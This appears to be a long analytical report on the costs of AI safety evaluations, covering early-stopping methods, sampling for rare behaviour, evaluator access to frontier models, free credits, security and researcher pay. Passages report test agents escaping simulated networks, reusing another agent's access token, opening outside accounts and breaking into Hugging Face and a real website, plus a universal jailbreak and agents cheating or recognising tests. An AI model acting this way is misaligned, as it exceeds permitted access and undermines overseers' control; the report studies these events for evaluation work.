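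On SWE-bench Verified, with a threshold of 95%, the predictor stopped about 35% of runs early and was correct on about 95% of those. This saved 26% of the steps, 33% of the input tokens and 29% of the output tokens. Agents' scores changed by 1.1 percentage points on average, and their ranking barely changed. A threshold of 75% saved 63% of the steps, but the average change in scores rose to 4.1 points. On a test of command-line work, the savings fell to about 18% of steps when the agent used software that was not in the predictor's training data.

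A 30% saving would cut the cost of running Claude 5 on SWE-bench Verified from $715 to about $500, which is useful to a team that repeats a test dozens of times while building an agent. But the saving is small compared with the growth in the cost of testing record-holding models. If that cost triples every year, the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' range, a one-time 30% saving offsets about four months of growth.

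The errors are also a problem for safety work because they tend to understate what the strongest agents can do. *EarlyEval* lists results for the three leading agents in each of four comparisons, and all twelve scores were lower than in full runs, by up to 4.6 points. This is probably because the predictor learned mostly from weaker agents, and the strongest agents sometimes recover from positions where weaker ones fail. Such errors are tolerable when ranking products, but a test of whether a new model can carry out an attack needs to capture those recoveries.

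Stopping early also removes behaviour that a safety researcher may want to see. In one run that *EarlyEval* uses as an example, the agent made the correct repair at step 23 and then carried on testing until step 45. Those last 22 steps waste money if the researcher only needs a score, but the end of a run may be the most useful part for studying what agents do after they finish a job, or whether they cheat when they get stuck. *EarlyEval* recommends full runs for final published scores, and its method can't help with a new test that has no earlier runs to learn from.

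### Smaller samples and rare behaviour

A simpler way to save money is to run fewer tasks. Contributors to Inspect Evals who can't afford to run a full evaluation may check their work on a random sample that costs at most $100 or covers 10% to 20% of the data. The maintainers warn that this adds noise and can miss rare but important cases.

Researchers with small budgets can use statistics to avoid paying for unnecessary repeats. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* describes a way to decide how many times to repeat each question. The researcher runs 100 random questions ten times each, then measures how much the score on a single question varies between repeats and how much average scores vary between questions. Once the first variance, divided by the number of repeats, is much smaller than the second, further repeats add little, and the money is better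 spent on new questions.

The paper also recommends comparing two models question by question, which costs nothing extra and removes the variation from some questions being harder than others. If the two models' scores on the same questions have a correlation of 0.5, half as many questions give the same precision.

These methods work well for averages but help much less with rare behaviour, such as an agent sabotaging its task once in a thousand runs. If a behaviour occurs with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table uses this formula and a price of $1.43 per run, which is what Claude 5 cost per task on SWE-bench Verified.

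| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance of seeing it in 100 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance | Cost of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 runs | 63% | 299 | $430 |
| 1 in 1,000 runs | 10% | 2,995 | $4,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 runs | 1% | 29,956 | $43,000 |

On Commit0, where running Claude 5 cost about $12.50 per task, the runs in the last row would cost roughly $374,000. These amounts pay for enough runs to have a good chance of seeing the behaviour once. Measuring how common it is, or showing that one model does it less than another, takes many more runs.

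Researchers can reduce the number of trials needed to observe a behaviour by designing situations that make it more likely, and a good design may help more than a tenfold increase in budget. However, the results then describe behaviour in the designed situation, and models increasingly recognise tests. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators therefore have to try to work out how a model that knows it is being watched would behave elsewhere.

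### Sharing results

Many groups pay to run the same tests on the same models. The Inspect Evals maintainers have called for a shared database of trusted results so that organisations can stop duplicating each other's work.

Messier shows how much such a database could save. Krsteski and colleagues obtained the results for 24 of its 30 tests from public sources and paid for new runs on only six. They used the combined records to rank 74 models by general capability and, without further runs, compared their ranking with Epoch AI's published index, finding a correlation of 0.84.

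Detailed records also let researchers learn more from runs already paid for. On the legal test, agents succeeded in only 0.17% of attempts under the official rule, which requires them to pass every check. A researcher with only the final scores would have learned almost nothing from an expensive set of runs. But agents passed about 29% of the individual checks on average, and those results were enough to tell stronger agents from weaker ones.

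Shared records can't cover a model that came out this week, so somebody has to pay for the first runs, which are often the ones that matter most for safety. Old records may also lack the data needed to answer new questions. A file of scores doesn't show whether an agent tried to deceive its user, although a full transcript might. Messier includes full transcripts for all of its new runs, so other researchers can search them for behaviour that nobody was looking for at the time.

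Publishing tests adds to their cost, because models and agents can then find the answers and somebody has to pay for replacements. The study of research agents found that the open agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in one older medical test. Zhu found signs consistent with leaks into training data in six of the nine established tests that could be checked. Testers could avoid part of the replacement cost by publishing results while keeping the questions private, but in 2025 the Inspect Evals maintainers found no standard way for outside groups to use a private test without risking a leak.

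## Access to frontier models and free credits

A research group can buy tokens or GPU-hours from any seller, but only a model's developer can give the group access before release, turn off the model's safeguards for it or share the company's records with it. Outside researchers work at four levels of access.

| Level | What the researcher can use | Does money buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public paid use | The released model, with its safeguards on | Yes, up to the developer's usage limits |
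| Use with fewer safeguards | A version that refuses less, or has its misuse filters off | No, the developer must approve the user |
| Pre-release use | A model that is not yet on sale | No, the developer chooses the testers |
| Internal access | Models that only staff use, parameters (weights), training data, incident records | No, evaluators negotiate each case |

A developer can combine these, for example by offering an unreleased model with its filters off. Access also varies in depth. With black-box access, evaluators send inputs and read outputs. With grey-box access, they can also see some of the model's intermediate calculations, and with white-box access they can see all of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access as often limited to black-box and dependent on the developer's discretion.

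### Paid use and use with fewer safeguards

Safety researchers can buy public access to frontier models at listed prices, but this access has drawbacks for their work. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that safeguards can hide a model's capabilities and that usage limits may leave too few runs for a statistically significant result. Any dangerous capability found this way is also in a model that is already on the market.

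Safeguards matter most in biology and cybersecurity. Developers can add classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests, so a customer who tests a model's hacking ability may measure the classifier instead. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 with the cyber classifiers off, according to OpenAI (2026). Some models also come with know-your-customer checks or government restrictions on who may use them. Companies thus reserve the strongest cyber capabilities for users they approve, and researchers can't get that approval through more funding alone.

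OpenAI set out its terms for outside testers in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). By default, it gives them models that are public or ready for release. When it judges that a test needs more access, it may provide a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, or let testers read the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering.

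Even a government body can lack access to a model when it needs it. AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not run the tests to verify the final version.

### Days instead of weeks

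In July 2026 some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with unreleased models, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers also often have to share one connection with other testers, and the company caps its use, so they can't run large tests before the launch. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thought both problems arose because companies grant access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". These accounts come from a few people, some unnamed, and can't show how common these conditions are.

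SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed its terms for testing OpenAI's Astra before release. OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days, but it got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, at least 20 business days are often necessary. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

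SecureBio's four business days fell within six calendar days. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-thousand behaviour, an evaluator needed about 3,000 runs, costing $4,300. Finishing them in six days would take 21 runs an hour, day and night. A donor who paid for the runs still could not raise the cap on a shared connection.

It is less clear whether testing periods have become shorter in general. AISI and Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, so very short periods are not new. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues saw some improvement, with longer periods and access to chains of thought in some recent evaluations. The evidence consists of single cases, and no source cited here tracks the same evaluators over several years.

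Access also comes with conditions on what evaluators can publish. OpenAI's sample contract treats the output of unreleased models as confidential and requires evaluators to get written approval before publishing. Some discussions in autumn 2026 were about loosening such terms. Until early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over reports by evaluators working inside their offices, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it kept the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it only redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

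### Internal models and records

Companies use some models themselves before they sell them. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had built two models more advanced than Claude Mythos 5. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were using the stronger one, Model 2, heavily to write software and produce training data. Anthropic called it a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, although a smaller step than Mythos Preview had been in April. Customers could not buy access to Model 2, though one company's disclosure doesn't establish how far internal models are typically ahead of those on sale.

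Internal models matter for safety because they can do harm before anyone outside the company uses them. In July 2026, during safety tests, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argued afterwards that public release was no longer the important barrier.

METR got unusually broad access in early 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it test their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. None of them had the right to approve the final report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements, but each could redact its own non-public information or leave the project without METR telling the public.

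Later that year, companies began letting evaluators work inside their offices. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, and in November the company signed agreements with four organisations. The blogger Zvi describes the terms of the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months, two public reports |
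| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's tests of model behaviour after training | Six weeks, no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some public findings |

The assessors can see things that no outsider could buy, including source code, training data and intermediate versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the staff's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of work had no standards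 yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

This kind of access takes a lot of labour. Apollo Research's team amounts to two full-time staff for a year to study one company. Reuters reports that companies have also discussed barring evaluators from working inside more than one company at a time. A nonprofit would then need a separate team for each company. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly to act as its first embedded evaluator, but that the nonprofits it is discussing similar projects with would use their own funding. Donors would therefore pay for those projects.

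A short visit can also leave too little time to read the records. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had two days at OpenAI's offices, and later four more, to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

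Developers of closed models almost never give evaluators the weights. Evaluators who use an API have to show the developer their test questions, which makes it hard to keep a test private. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a possible solution, a trial in which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute tested Google's Gemini on questions that Google couldn't see, while Google kept the model hidden. The trial relied on hardware that proves which program it is running, and the evaluators still had to trust Google for part of the process.

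### Free credits

Evaluators can often use models for free. METR accepts no money from AI companies but uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from them for evaluations, research and engineering. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors direct payment, subsidised model use or both as compensation, though some decline it.

The gifts on MATS's list are modest. In March 2026 OpenAI gave it access to ChatGPT Pro and the coding agent Codex, worth an estimated $120,000. Anthropic gave $35,000 in API credits in late 2024. The Google award mentioned earlier came through a programme for academics and was worth about 0.5% of the cash donations that MATS lists for 2025. Thinking Machines, another AI company, also gave credits in 2025, but MATS doesn't list their value. ITPro reports that OpenAI's researchers each use around $600 of tokens a day, so $120,000 would cover one researcher for 200 days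 at that rate.

Governments mostly offer computing power. The US National AI Research Resource pilot and Britain's AI Research Resource give approved researchers free chip time. This helps with interpretability and training studies, but the programs can't provide access to a company's unreleased model. AISI also helps fund METR, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical assistance.

Free tokens can hide part of the cost of research. METR (2026) reports that in March an attacker stole a key to its account for public models and used about $600,000 of donated credits over three weeks. The theft didn't stand out because METR's staff were used to heavy model use and to error messages about usage limits. A paying customer would probably have noticed an extra $200,000 a week, but METR wasn't paying for the tokens and said this meant there was "no natural token spend ceiling".

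If an evaluator spends $2 million in cash in a year and uses free tokens with a list price of $1 million, its cash budget understates the resources behind its work by up to a third. Adding the full $1 million may overstate the cost, though. If the evaluator had to pay for tokens, it might buy only $400,000 worth, so its donors would need to provide $2.4 million in total and it would do fewer tests. Free tokens also distort comparisons over time, because if each study needs ten times as many tokens as before and companies donate all of them, the cash cost of a study doesn't change.

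### Independence

Evaluators disagree about whether to accept support from the companies they assess. OpenAI argues that paying assessors helps keep the field well funded, and says payment never depends on the results. Free tokens also let a nonprofit spend more of its donors' money on staff. METR accepts non-cash support but not money, saying that independent funding lets it choose its research and keep its findings accurate. It also can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, which excludes many people who know the subject well and have money to give.

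METR acknowledges that the line it draws doesn't remove the problem. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, it wrote that free use and its work on non-public models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". In its risk report, it said the need for good relationships had affected its decisions, including which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. METR stood by its conclusions, and it has documented serious failures at companies it depends on, including the Hugging Face break-in.

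The free credits are probably a smaller threat to METR's independence than its reliance on the companies for access, because donors could pay its whole token bill but it would still need the companies' permission to test unreleased models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that changing this would take laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be. The European Union's AI Act recommends such evaluations but doesn't require them.

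Paid contractors may have other conflicts. Accenture already works with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's products to businesses. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Such a rule would favour nonprofits and so increase what donors have to pay.

### Security costs

Evaluators who hold a company's secrets have to protect them. METR has a SOC 2 Type I security certification and keeps confidential material behind internal barriers, so that most of its researchers can work without seeing it. It also commissions or carries out security tests and audits at least once a year, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026).

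These measures became more expensive in 2026. Two months after the theft of its credits, METR learned that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search its systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. METR took nearly all its public services offline while it investigated. It has since hired a security lead and bought more help from Calif, its outside security firm, and it plans to add a full-time security engineer. METR found no evidence that the attackers had reached sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near-misses.

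METR didn't publish a total, but most of this spending is fixed. An evaluator needs a security lead whether it tests two unreleased models a year or ten, so small groups pay more per test. A group that studies only public or open-weight models can spend much less.

Evaluators also need to contain the models they test. In AISI's July 2026 tests, agents had internet access to download tools, but some went beyond the simulated networks they were meant to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol used another agent's access token and opened accounts with outside internet services. AISI noticed unusual data transfers three days after the tests began and contained the activity within about an hour. In a separate test by the security company Irregular, a configuration mistake let OpenAI's models reach the internet, where one broke into a real website. OpenAI then said it would review how it handles requests for fewer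 safeguards and how testers isolate and monitor its models. Stricter conditions would reduce the risk of another incident, but some groups may not be able to afford them.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

Researchers can avoid many of these restrictions by studying open-weight models. They can publish without anyone's permission, retrain the model and see its internal calculations, which can make their tests better as well as cheaper. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which testers who could see a model's internal state assessed it more reliably than testers who could only send it questions. Epoch AI has estimated that open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so researchers who use them are still studying fairly recent technology.

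| Question | Can an open-weight model answer it? |
|---|---|
| Does a new method for reading a model's internals work? | Yes, subject to checks on newer models |
| Does safety training remove a fault that researchers have planted? | Yes, for models of that kind |
| What could a criminal do with a model that no company can withdraw? | Yes, and it is the right model to study |
| What can the most capable model do before its release? | No |
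| Do a company's own filters prevent misuse? | No |
| What have a company's agents done inside its systems? | No |

A four-month delay makes little difference to the first two questions, but it is too long for a pre-release test. The delay is longer when measured against internal models. If a company's staff use a model for two months before it goes on sale, an open-weight equivalent arrives about six months after they started using it.

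Models with equal scores may also behave differently. A developer's training methods affect whether a model cheats, recognises tests or hides its reasoning, so an open-weight model may have the same skills as a closed one but different faults. Cost can be another obstacle, since the largest open-weight models need the high-memory chips whose rental prices more than doubled in 2026.

METR's record gives some idea of how far an evaluator of frontier models can rely on substitutes. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on individual models or pairs of models, from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced three of them without the developers' involvement, all in 2025 and all on Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. It wrote the other twelve, on OpenAI and Anthropic models, in partnership with the companies.

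## Pay at AI companies and safety nonprofits

Nonprofits that study frontier models often want to hire the same people as the companies that build those models. When company pay rises, a nonprofit can raise its own pay, hire less experienced staff or leave positions empty. Only the raise in pay is recorded as a higher input price.

Pay is harder to track than the price of chips or tokens because most of it is private. Four kinds of public sources each cover part of it.

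| Source | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Job advertisements | The salary an employer expects to pay | They usually leave out equity, and the ranges are wide |
| Self-reported databases, such as Levels.fyi | Pay that employees choose to submit, often including equity | Contributors may not be typical, and the value of equity depends on an assumed share price |
| US nonprofits' tax filings | What an organisation paid its leaders and best-paid staff | They come out late and omit many junior staff |
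| Press reports | Offers that journalists hear about | Exceptional offers make better stories |

METR advertises a base salary range for its *Member of Technical Staff, Research* role, but says pay might be "much higher" for very experienced and exceptional researchers.

### Salary and equity at AI companies

The largest reported offers are far more than a nonprofit could pay. Konrad (2025), in *What OpenAI Researcher Salaries Tell Us About The AI Talent Battle*, wrote that top researchers could get more than $10 million a year for changing employers, after Meta's attempts to hire from OpenAI raised pay at the top of the market. That amount would cover the base salaries of about 25 researchers at the middle of METR's current range. Realtid's *Hoppade av OpenAI för att starta rival*, a Swedish account of reporting by Business Insider, mentions even larger offers of several billion kronor (hundreds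 of millions of dollars) in cash and shares over several years.

These offers went to a few people whom several companies wanted to hire at once, so they are poor evidence of what a company pays an engineer who maintains its training software or a safety researcher three years out of a PhD.

For ordinary technical staff, there is better evidence on salary than on equity. METR's *Careers* describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs", and its range for researchers in mid-2026 was about $286,000 to $503,000. If the description is accurate, many researchers at the leading companies earn base salaries in that range. But the description comes from a recruitment page, and "competitive" need not mean equal. An older general advertisement in the job feed of METR (2026) calls METR's pay competitive with technology jobs in the San Francisco Bay Area, "excluding equity".

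Equity probably accounts for most of the pay gap between METR and the companies, but the amount a typical employee receives is the most important figure missing from the public evidence. It is also hard to express as a single number. If, for example, an AI company offered a researcher a salary of $400,000 and shares worth $2 million at the time of the offer, with the shares received in equal parts over four years, the researcher's total compensation each year would depend on the share price.

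| Share price after the offer | Salary | Shares received in a year | Total compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to zero | $400,000 | $0 | $400,000 |
| Stays the same | $400,000 | $500,000 | $900,000 |
| Triples | $400,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,900,000 |

A nonprofit that pays $400,000 matches this company's salary in all three cases, but in the last one it pays only about a fifth of the company's total compensation. The gap can therefore widen by a million dollars a year without either employer changing a salary. Employees of a private company may also be unable to sell their shares when they want to, so most people value $500,000 in shares less than $500,000 in cash.

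The timing of equity affects when people change jobs. New employees in the technology industry commonly receive their first shares after twelve months, and anyone who leaves earlier gets none. Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, lost 13 of its original 42 staff in little more than a year, including three of its six founders. Realtid reports that several of them left as early employees passed the twelve-month mark. Meta hired at least seven of the company's staff. A rival company can offer its own shares to replace those a recruit gives up, but a nonprofit has none to offer, so it has to find people who are willing to give up the money or have already received it.

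### Nonprofit pay in tax filings and fellowships

US nonprofits report the pay of their officers and certain highly paid employees on a public annual tax return, Form 990. Ryan Kidd of MATS collected these figures for AI safety and effective altruism organisations from 2019 to 2023, as part of a review of MATS's own salaries. He found that staff were generally well paid, most commonly around $178,000 in 2023. A long tail of higher salaries would have put the median somewhat above that.

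The filings leave out many people who earned less than $100,000, although Kidd thought this had little effect on the medians. His sample also included Open Philanthropy's nonprofit staff, who give out grants, and excluded OpenAI's nonprofit. The figures therefore describe the better-paid employees of a mix of organisations, only some of which are safety research groups.

Kidd also found that organisations of similar size paid quite different amounts for equivalent roles, and gave Redwood Research and FAR AI, two technical safety groups, as an example. He suspected that the main reason was differences in funding, and possibly also inconsistent pay policies. If he was right, pay at a safety nonprofit depends partly on how much money it has raised, as well as on what its staff could earn elsewhere. Because pay varies between organisations, METR's salaries can't be taken as typical of the whole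 field.

The bottom of METR's 2026 pay range is 60% above Kidd's figure for 2023, but the gap doesn't measure how fast pay has risen. METR's range covers technical staff at one well-funded evaluator, while Kidd's figure covers employees of every kind across a broad group.

Fellowships allow a closer comparison between companies and nonprofits, because both run them for people new to safety research. Anthropic's stipend would come to about $200,000 over a full year, and MATS's stipend for its January 2027 cohort would come to about $77,000. Anthropic pays its fellows 2.6 times as much, excluding any housing or meals either programme provides. MATS's stipend is 28% higher than in autumn 2026, but two cohorts are too few to show a trend.

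### METR's advertised salaries since 2024

METR's repeated advertisements for researchers show how its pay has changed. The table dates each advertisement by when a copy was online, which may be some time after METR wrote it.

| Date | Role | Base salary | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| No date | Machine learning research engineer or scientist | $158,000–276,000 | $217,000 |
| May 2024 | Research scientist | $158,000–365,000 | $261,500 |
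| May 2024 | Research engineer | $180,000–420,000 | $300,000 |
| December 2025 | Research stream lead | $250,000–450,000 | $350,000 |
| March 2026 | Member of technical staff, research | $250,000–450,000 | $350,000 |
| June 2026 | Member of technical staff | $285,548–503,116 | $394,332 |
| August 2026 | Member of technical staff, evaluation execution | $286,000–503,000 | $394,500 |

The best comparison is between March and June 2026. METR's June advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), appears to be the March one with a shorter title and a higher salary range. The lower limit rose 14% and the upper limit 12%. In March METR wanted researchers for several projects, but by June it was mainly hiring people to run evaluations, which takes more engineering and less research science. Some of the increase may reflect that change, but the March range also covered engineering-heavy research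 jobs, so METR probably raised its pay for similar people.

Comparisons over longer periods are less certain. In May 2024 METR offered research scientists one salary range and engineers a somewhat higher one. By 2026 it had merged its research posts into one. The upper limit in June 2026 was 38% above the 2024 limit for scientists and 20% above the one for engineers, which equals annual rises of 17% and 9% respectively. The lower limit rose much more, by 81% and 59%. METR may have stopped looking for junior researchers, in which case the rise in the lower limit reflects a change in whom it hires. The December 2025 post is also hard to compare with the others. That post, *Research Stream Lead*, involved managing other researchers, yet it had the same salary range as the broader research post of March 2026.

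The undated advertisement is probably the oldest. In it, METR describes a technical team of about 12 people and calls Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, "recent". Employers reuse old text in new advertisements, so this wording gives only a rough date. The top of the advertisement's salary range, $276,000, is below the bottom of the mid-2026 range.

Salary ranges also leave out benefits, which have grown. METR's older general advertisement listed only unlimited leave, health insurance, disability insurance and a mental health allowance as benefits. Staff now also get 21 weeks of parental leave, two catered meals a day, help with moving, and retirement contributions that match their own up to 8% of salary. The retirement match alone can be worth almost $23,000 a year at the bottom of the 2026 salary range.

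METR also pays high salaries outside research. It advertised for a *Head of People* at $275,000 to $315,000 in October 2024 and a *Technical Recruiter* at $150,000 to $200,000 the following month. In 2026, an infrastructure engineer with at least eight years' experience could earn $285,548 to $428,581. Some of this spending results from competition for researchers, since an organisation that struggles to fill its posts needs recruiters.

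### Money or talent

METR's leaders have given different reasons over time for its slow hiring. In an undated appeal for donations, Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, wrote that fundraising constrained recruiting "to some degree", especially because of the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies. The appeal probably dates from 2025, because a reply to METR says that a grant METR won in October 2024 came "last year".

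METR was still asking for money in late 2025, when it said in its *Progress Report* (2025) that each of its three main areas of work could make excellent use of around $5 million in 2026. It raised its advertised salaries the following spring. In its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, METR said it had made several good hires, which it credited to strong interest from candidates and generous donors.

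In August, however, Barnes told Business Insider that METR had raised substantial funding but was struggling to hire enough researchers because talent was scarce. Business Standard, which relayed the interview in September, reported that METR had about 35 staff and advertised salaries of up to $503,000. It added that METR had since secured about $71 million in commitments over six months. That is nearly five times the $15 million METR could have used across its three areas of work in 2026, although the commitments may cover several years.

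The simplest explanation is that METR's finances improved between the two statements, so it could afford higher salaries and became limited more by the supply of suitable people than by money.

The two statements also differ less than they first seem to. In the earlier appeal, METR already called growing its team with excellent researchers and engineers the central constraint on its work, and fundraising was one reason that was difficult. In the later interview, Barnes didn't claim that pay had stopped mattering. An employer that says it can't find enough talent usually means it can't find enough people who are good enough and will accept the pay and conditions it offers.

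METR could presumably attract a few more people by offering a million dollars a year. One reason not to is that a higher offer to a new recruit puts pressure on everybody else's pay. If an organisation has n employees on a salary of w₁ and must raise all of them to w₂ to hire one more, the true cost of the new person is:

Cost of one more hire = w₂ + n × (w₂ − w₁)

If a hypothetical group of 35 people who each earn $400,000 hired a 36th at $600,000 and raised everyone else's pay to match, the raises would cost $7 million a year on top of the new salary. Even a well-funded group could reasonably decide that the hire wasn't worth it. The group could avoid most of the raises by making an exception for one person, as METR says it might for exceptional researchers, but colleagues who do similar work may then ask for the same pay.

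Some of METR's hiring difficulties have little to do with pay. It wants technical staff in its Berkeley office three to five days a week, and it chooses people mainly through work tests and trials. Few people have both the research judgement and the engineering skill to run large tests of unreleased models, and training more takes years. METR also needs more of these people than before. It says in *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* that its evaluations are not yet fast, reliable or numerous enough to have a formal role in regulation, and that many of its plans depend on running far more evaluations.

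METR has made applying easier by shortening its trials for applicants. In an older job advertisement, it hoped for a trial of one to four weeks, which is hard to fit around a full-time job. Its trials now typically last about two days. As a nonprofit, METR can also usually sponsor foreign researchers for H-1B visas outside the annual cap, so they avoid the lottery that most company applicants face.

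The good news in June is also compatible with the complaint in August. METR's June report mentions researchers from top PhD programmes and contractors who became employees. METR could have hired well from those groups and still lacked experienced researchers, who get the best offers from companies. People also tend to stress success in a progress report for donors and what is missing in an interview about the state of AI safety.

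An extra dollar donated for salaries probably helped METR's hiring more in 2025 than in late 2026. This may not be true of smaller groups, which may still lose candidates because they can't afford half of what METR pays.

### Why some researchers accept less

Some people prefer to work for an organisation that doesn't sell the technology it assesses. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that METR was accountable to the public. Its staff can also study models from several competing companies, including some that outsiders can't use, and publish much of what they find. A researcher at an AI company sees more of that company's systems but usually needs its approval to publish.

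A researcher who cares about these things will accept a nonprofit's offer if:

nonprofit salary + value of independence and mission ≥ company salary + value of equity

The second term on the left is the most pay the researcher would give up each year to have the nonprofit job. This amount differs between people, and the field depends on those for whom it is high. Suppose 100 researchers could do a certain job, and the amounts they would give up are spread evenly between zero and $1 million a year. If the company's offer is worth $500,000 a year more than the nonprofit's, about 50 of them would choose the nonprofit. If rising share prices widen the gap to $900,000, only about 10 would, even if they all care about the mission as much as before.

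The nonprofit could win back ten people by raising pay by $100,000, but it would have to raise pay by $400,000 to restore the original number. The real distribution of how much people value independence is unknown. Many may value it very little or very highly, in which case moderate changes in pay would make little difference.

AI companies can also appeal to people's sense of mission. According to Stepmark's *August 7th Newsletter* (2026), which cites The Next Web, Anthropic keeps about 80% of its staff, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. The newsletter attributes Anthropic's retention to its mission, the quality of its research and employees' loyalty, while its rivals offer ever more money. The figures are weak evidence for that explanation, since Google DeepMind's rate is almost as high and Anthropic's staff also own shares that have become more valuable. They still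 suggest a problem for nonprofits, because a researcher who wants to reduce the risks from AI can join a company's safety team and have both the mission and the equity. A nonprofit's main remaining advantage is therefore its independence.

High company pay can also help nonprofits in the long run, because a researcher who has already sold a few million dollars' worth of shares needs a high salary less than one who is still paying off a student loan. Some people do move from companies to nonprofits. Barnes used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and in late 2025 METR hired the economist Tom Cunningham, most recently a data scientist at OpenAI. Their reasons for moving aren't public, and nonprofits would need many more such hires to offset the recruits they lose.

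Wealthy employees of AI companies could help pay nonprofit salaries, but METR no longer accepts their donations. At the time of its earlier fundraising appeal, it accepted donations from employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half of its funding. Because METR has excluded these donors while its pay has risen, it depends more on its remaining foundation and individual donors.

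### The dispute over high nonprofit salaries

Supporters of high salaries argue that low pay limits a nonprofit to people who can afford to earn less. That excludes many people with children, debts or relatives to support, and favours those who are young or already rich. Higher pay also gives experienced engineers outside the AI safety movement a reason to consider safety work. It may help to keep staff too, which matters in a small organisation because one departure can stop a project.

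A large percentage rise in pay can also mean a smaller percentage rise in the total cost of research. Suppose a researcher earns $300,000 a year and uses $200,000 of computing and other support. Hiring a better researcher for $450,000 instead raises the salary by 50% but the total cost by only 30%, from $500,000 to $650,000. The better researcher is worth the money if they produce at least 30% more useful work with the same support. This argument applies most to expensive tests of agents and least to policy and theory, where salaries make up most of the cost.

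One objection to high pay is that it attracts less committed people. Somebody who turns down a company's offer to take a low salary has shown that they care about the work. A nonprofit that pays almost as much as a company can't judge commitment this way, and its staff may leave as soon as they get a better offer. This could also affect an evaluator's work, since a researcher who hopes to join an AI company next year has a reason not to offend it. But low pay can also push researchers towards AI companies, and it favours people with private wealth as well as people who are committed. METR's work tests measure skill much better than they measure motives. No study has settled whether better-paid safety researchers are less committed.

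Another objection is that higher salaries at one nonprofit can raise costs for donors and other groups. If METR hires a researcher away from a safety group that pays $178,000, the most common level of pay in the 2023 filings, donors have to find at least $107,000 more a year for the same person. The research may improve if METR makes better use of them, but the field has not gained a researcher. The smaller group may then have to raise its own salaries to keep the rest of its staff. If METR hires from an AI company or another industry instead, the field does gain a researcher.

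The disagreement therefore depends largely on where well-paid recruits come from. In an online discussion, someone involved in METR's hiring said that only around two or three of its current employees had been working full-time on technical AI safety before they joined, and that METR tried not to pull people away from other good work. A critic replied that about half the people on METR's staff list had been around the AI safety field for four to eight years, either working on projects or looking for them. Both could be right, since many of those people may have been between projects, or in policy or operations jobs. But if they would soon have joined another safety group anyway, METR added fewer people to the field than the first count suggests.

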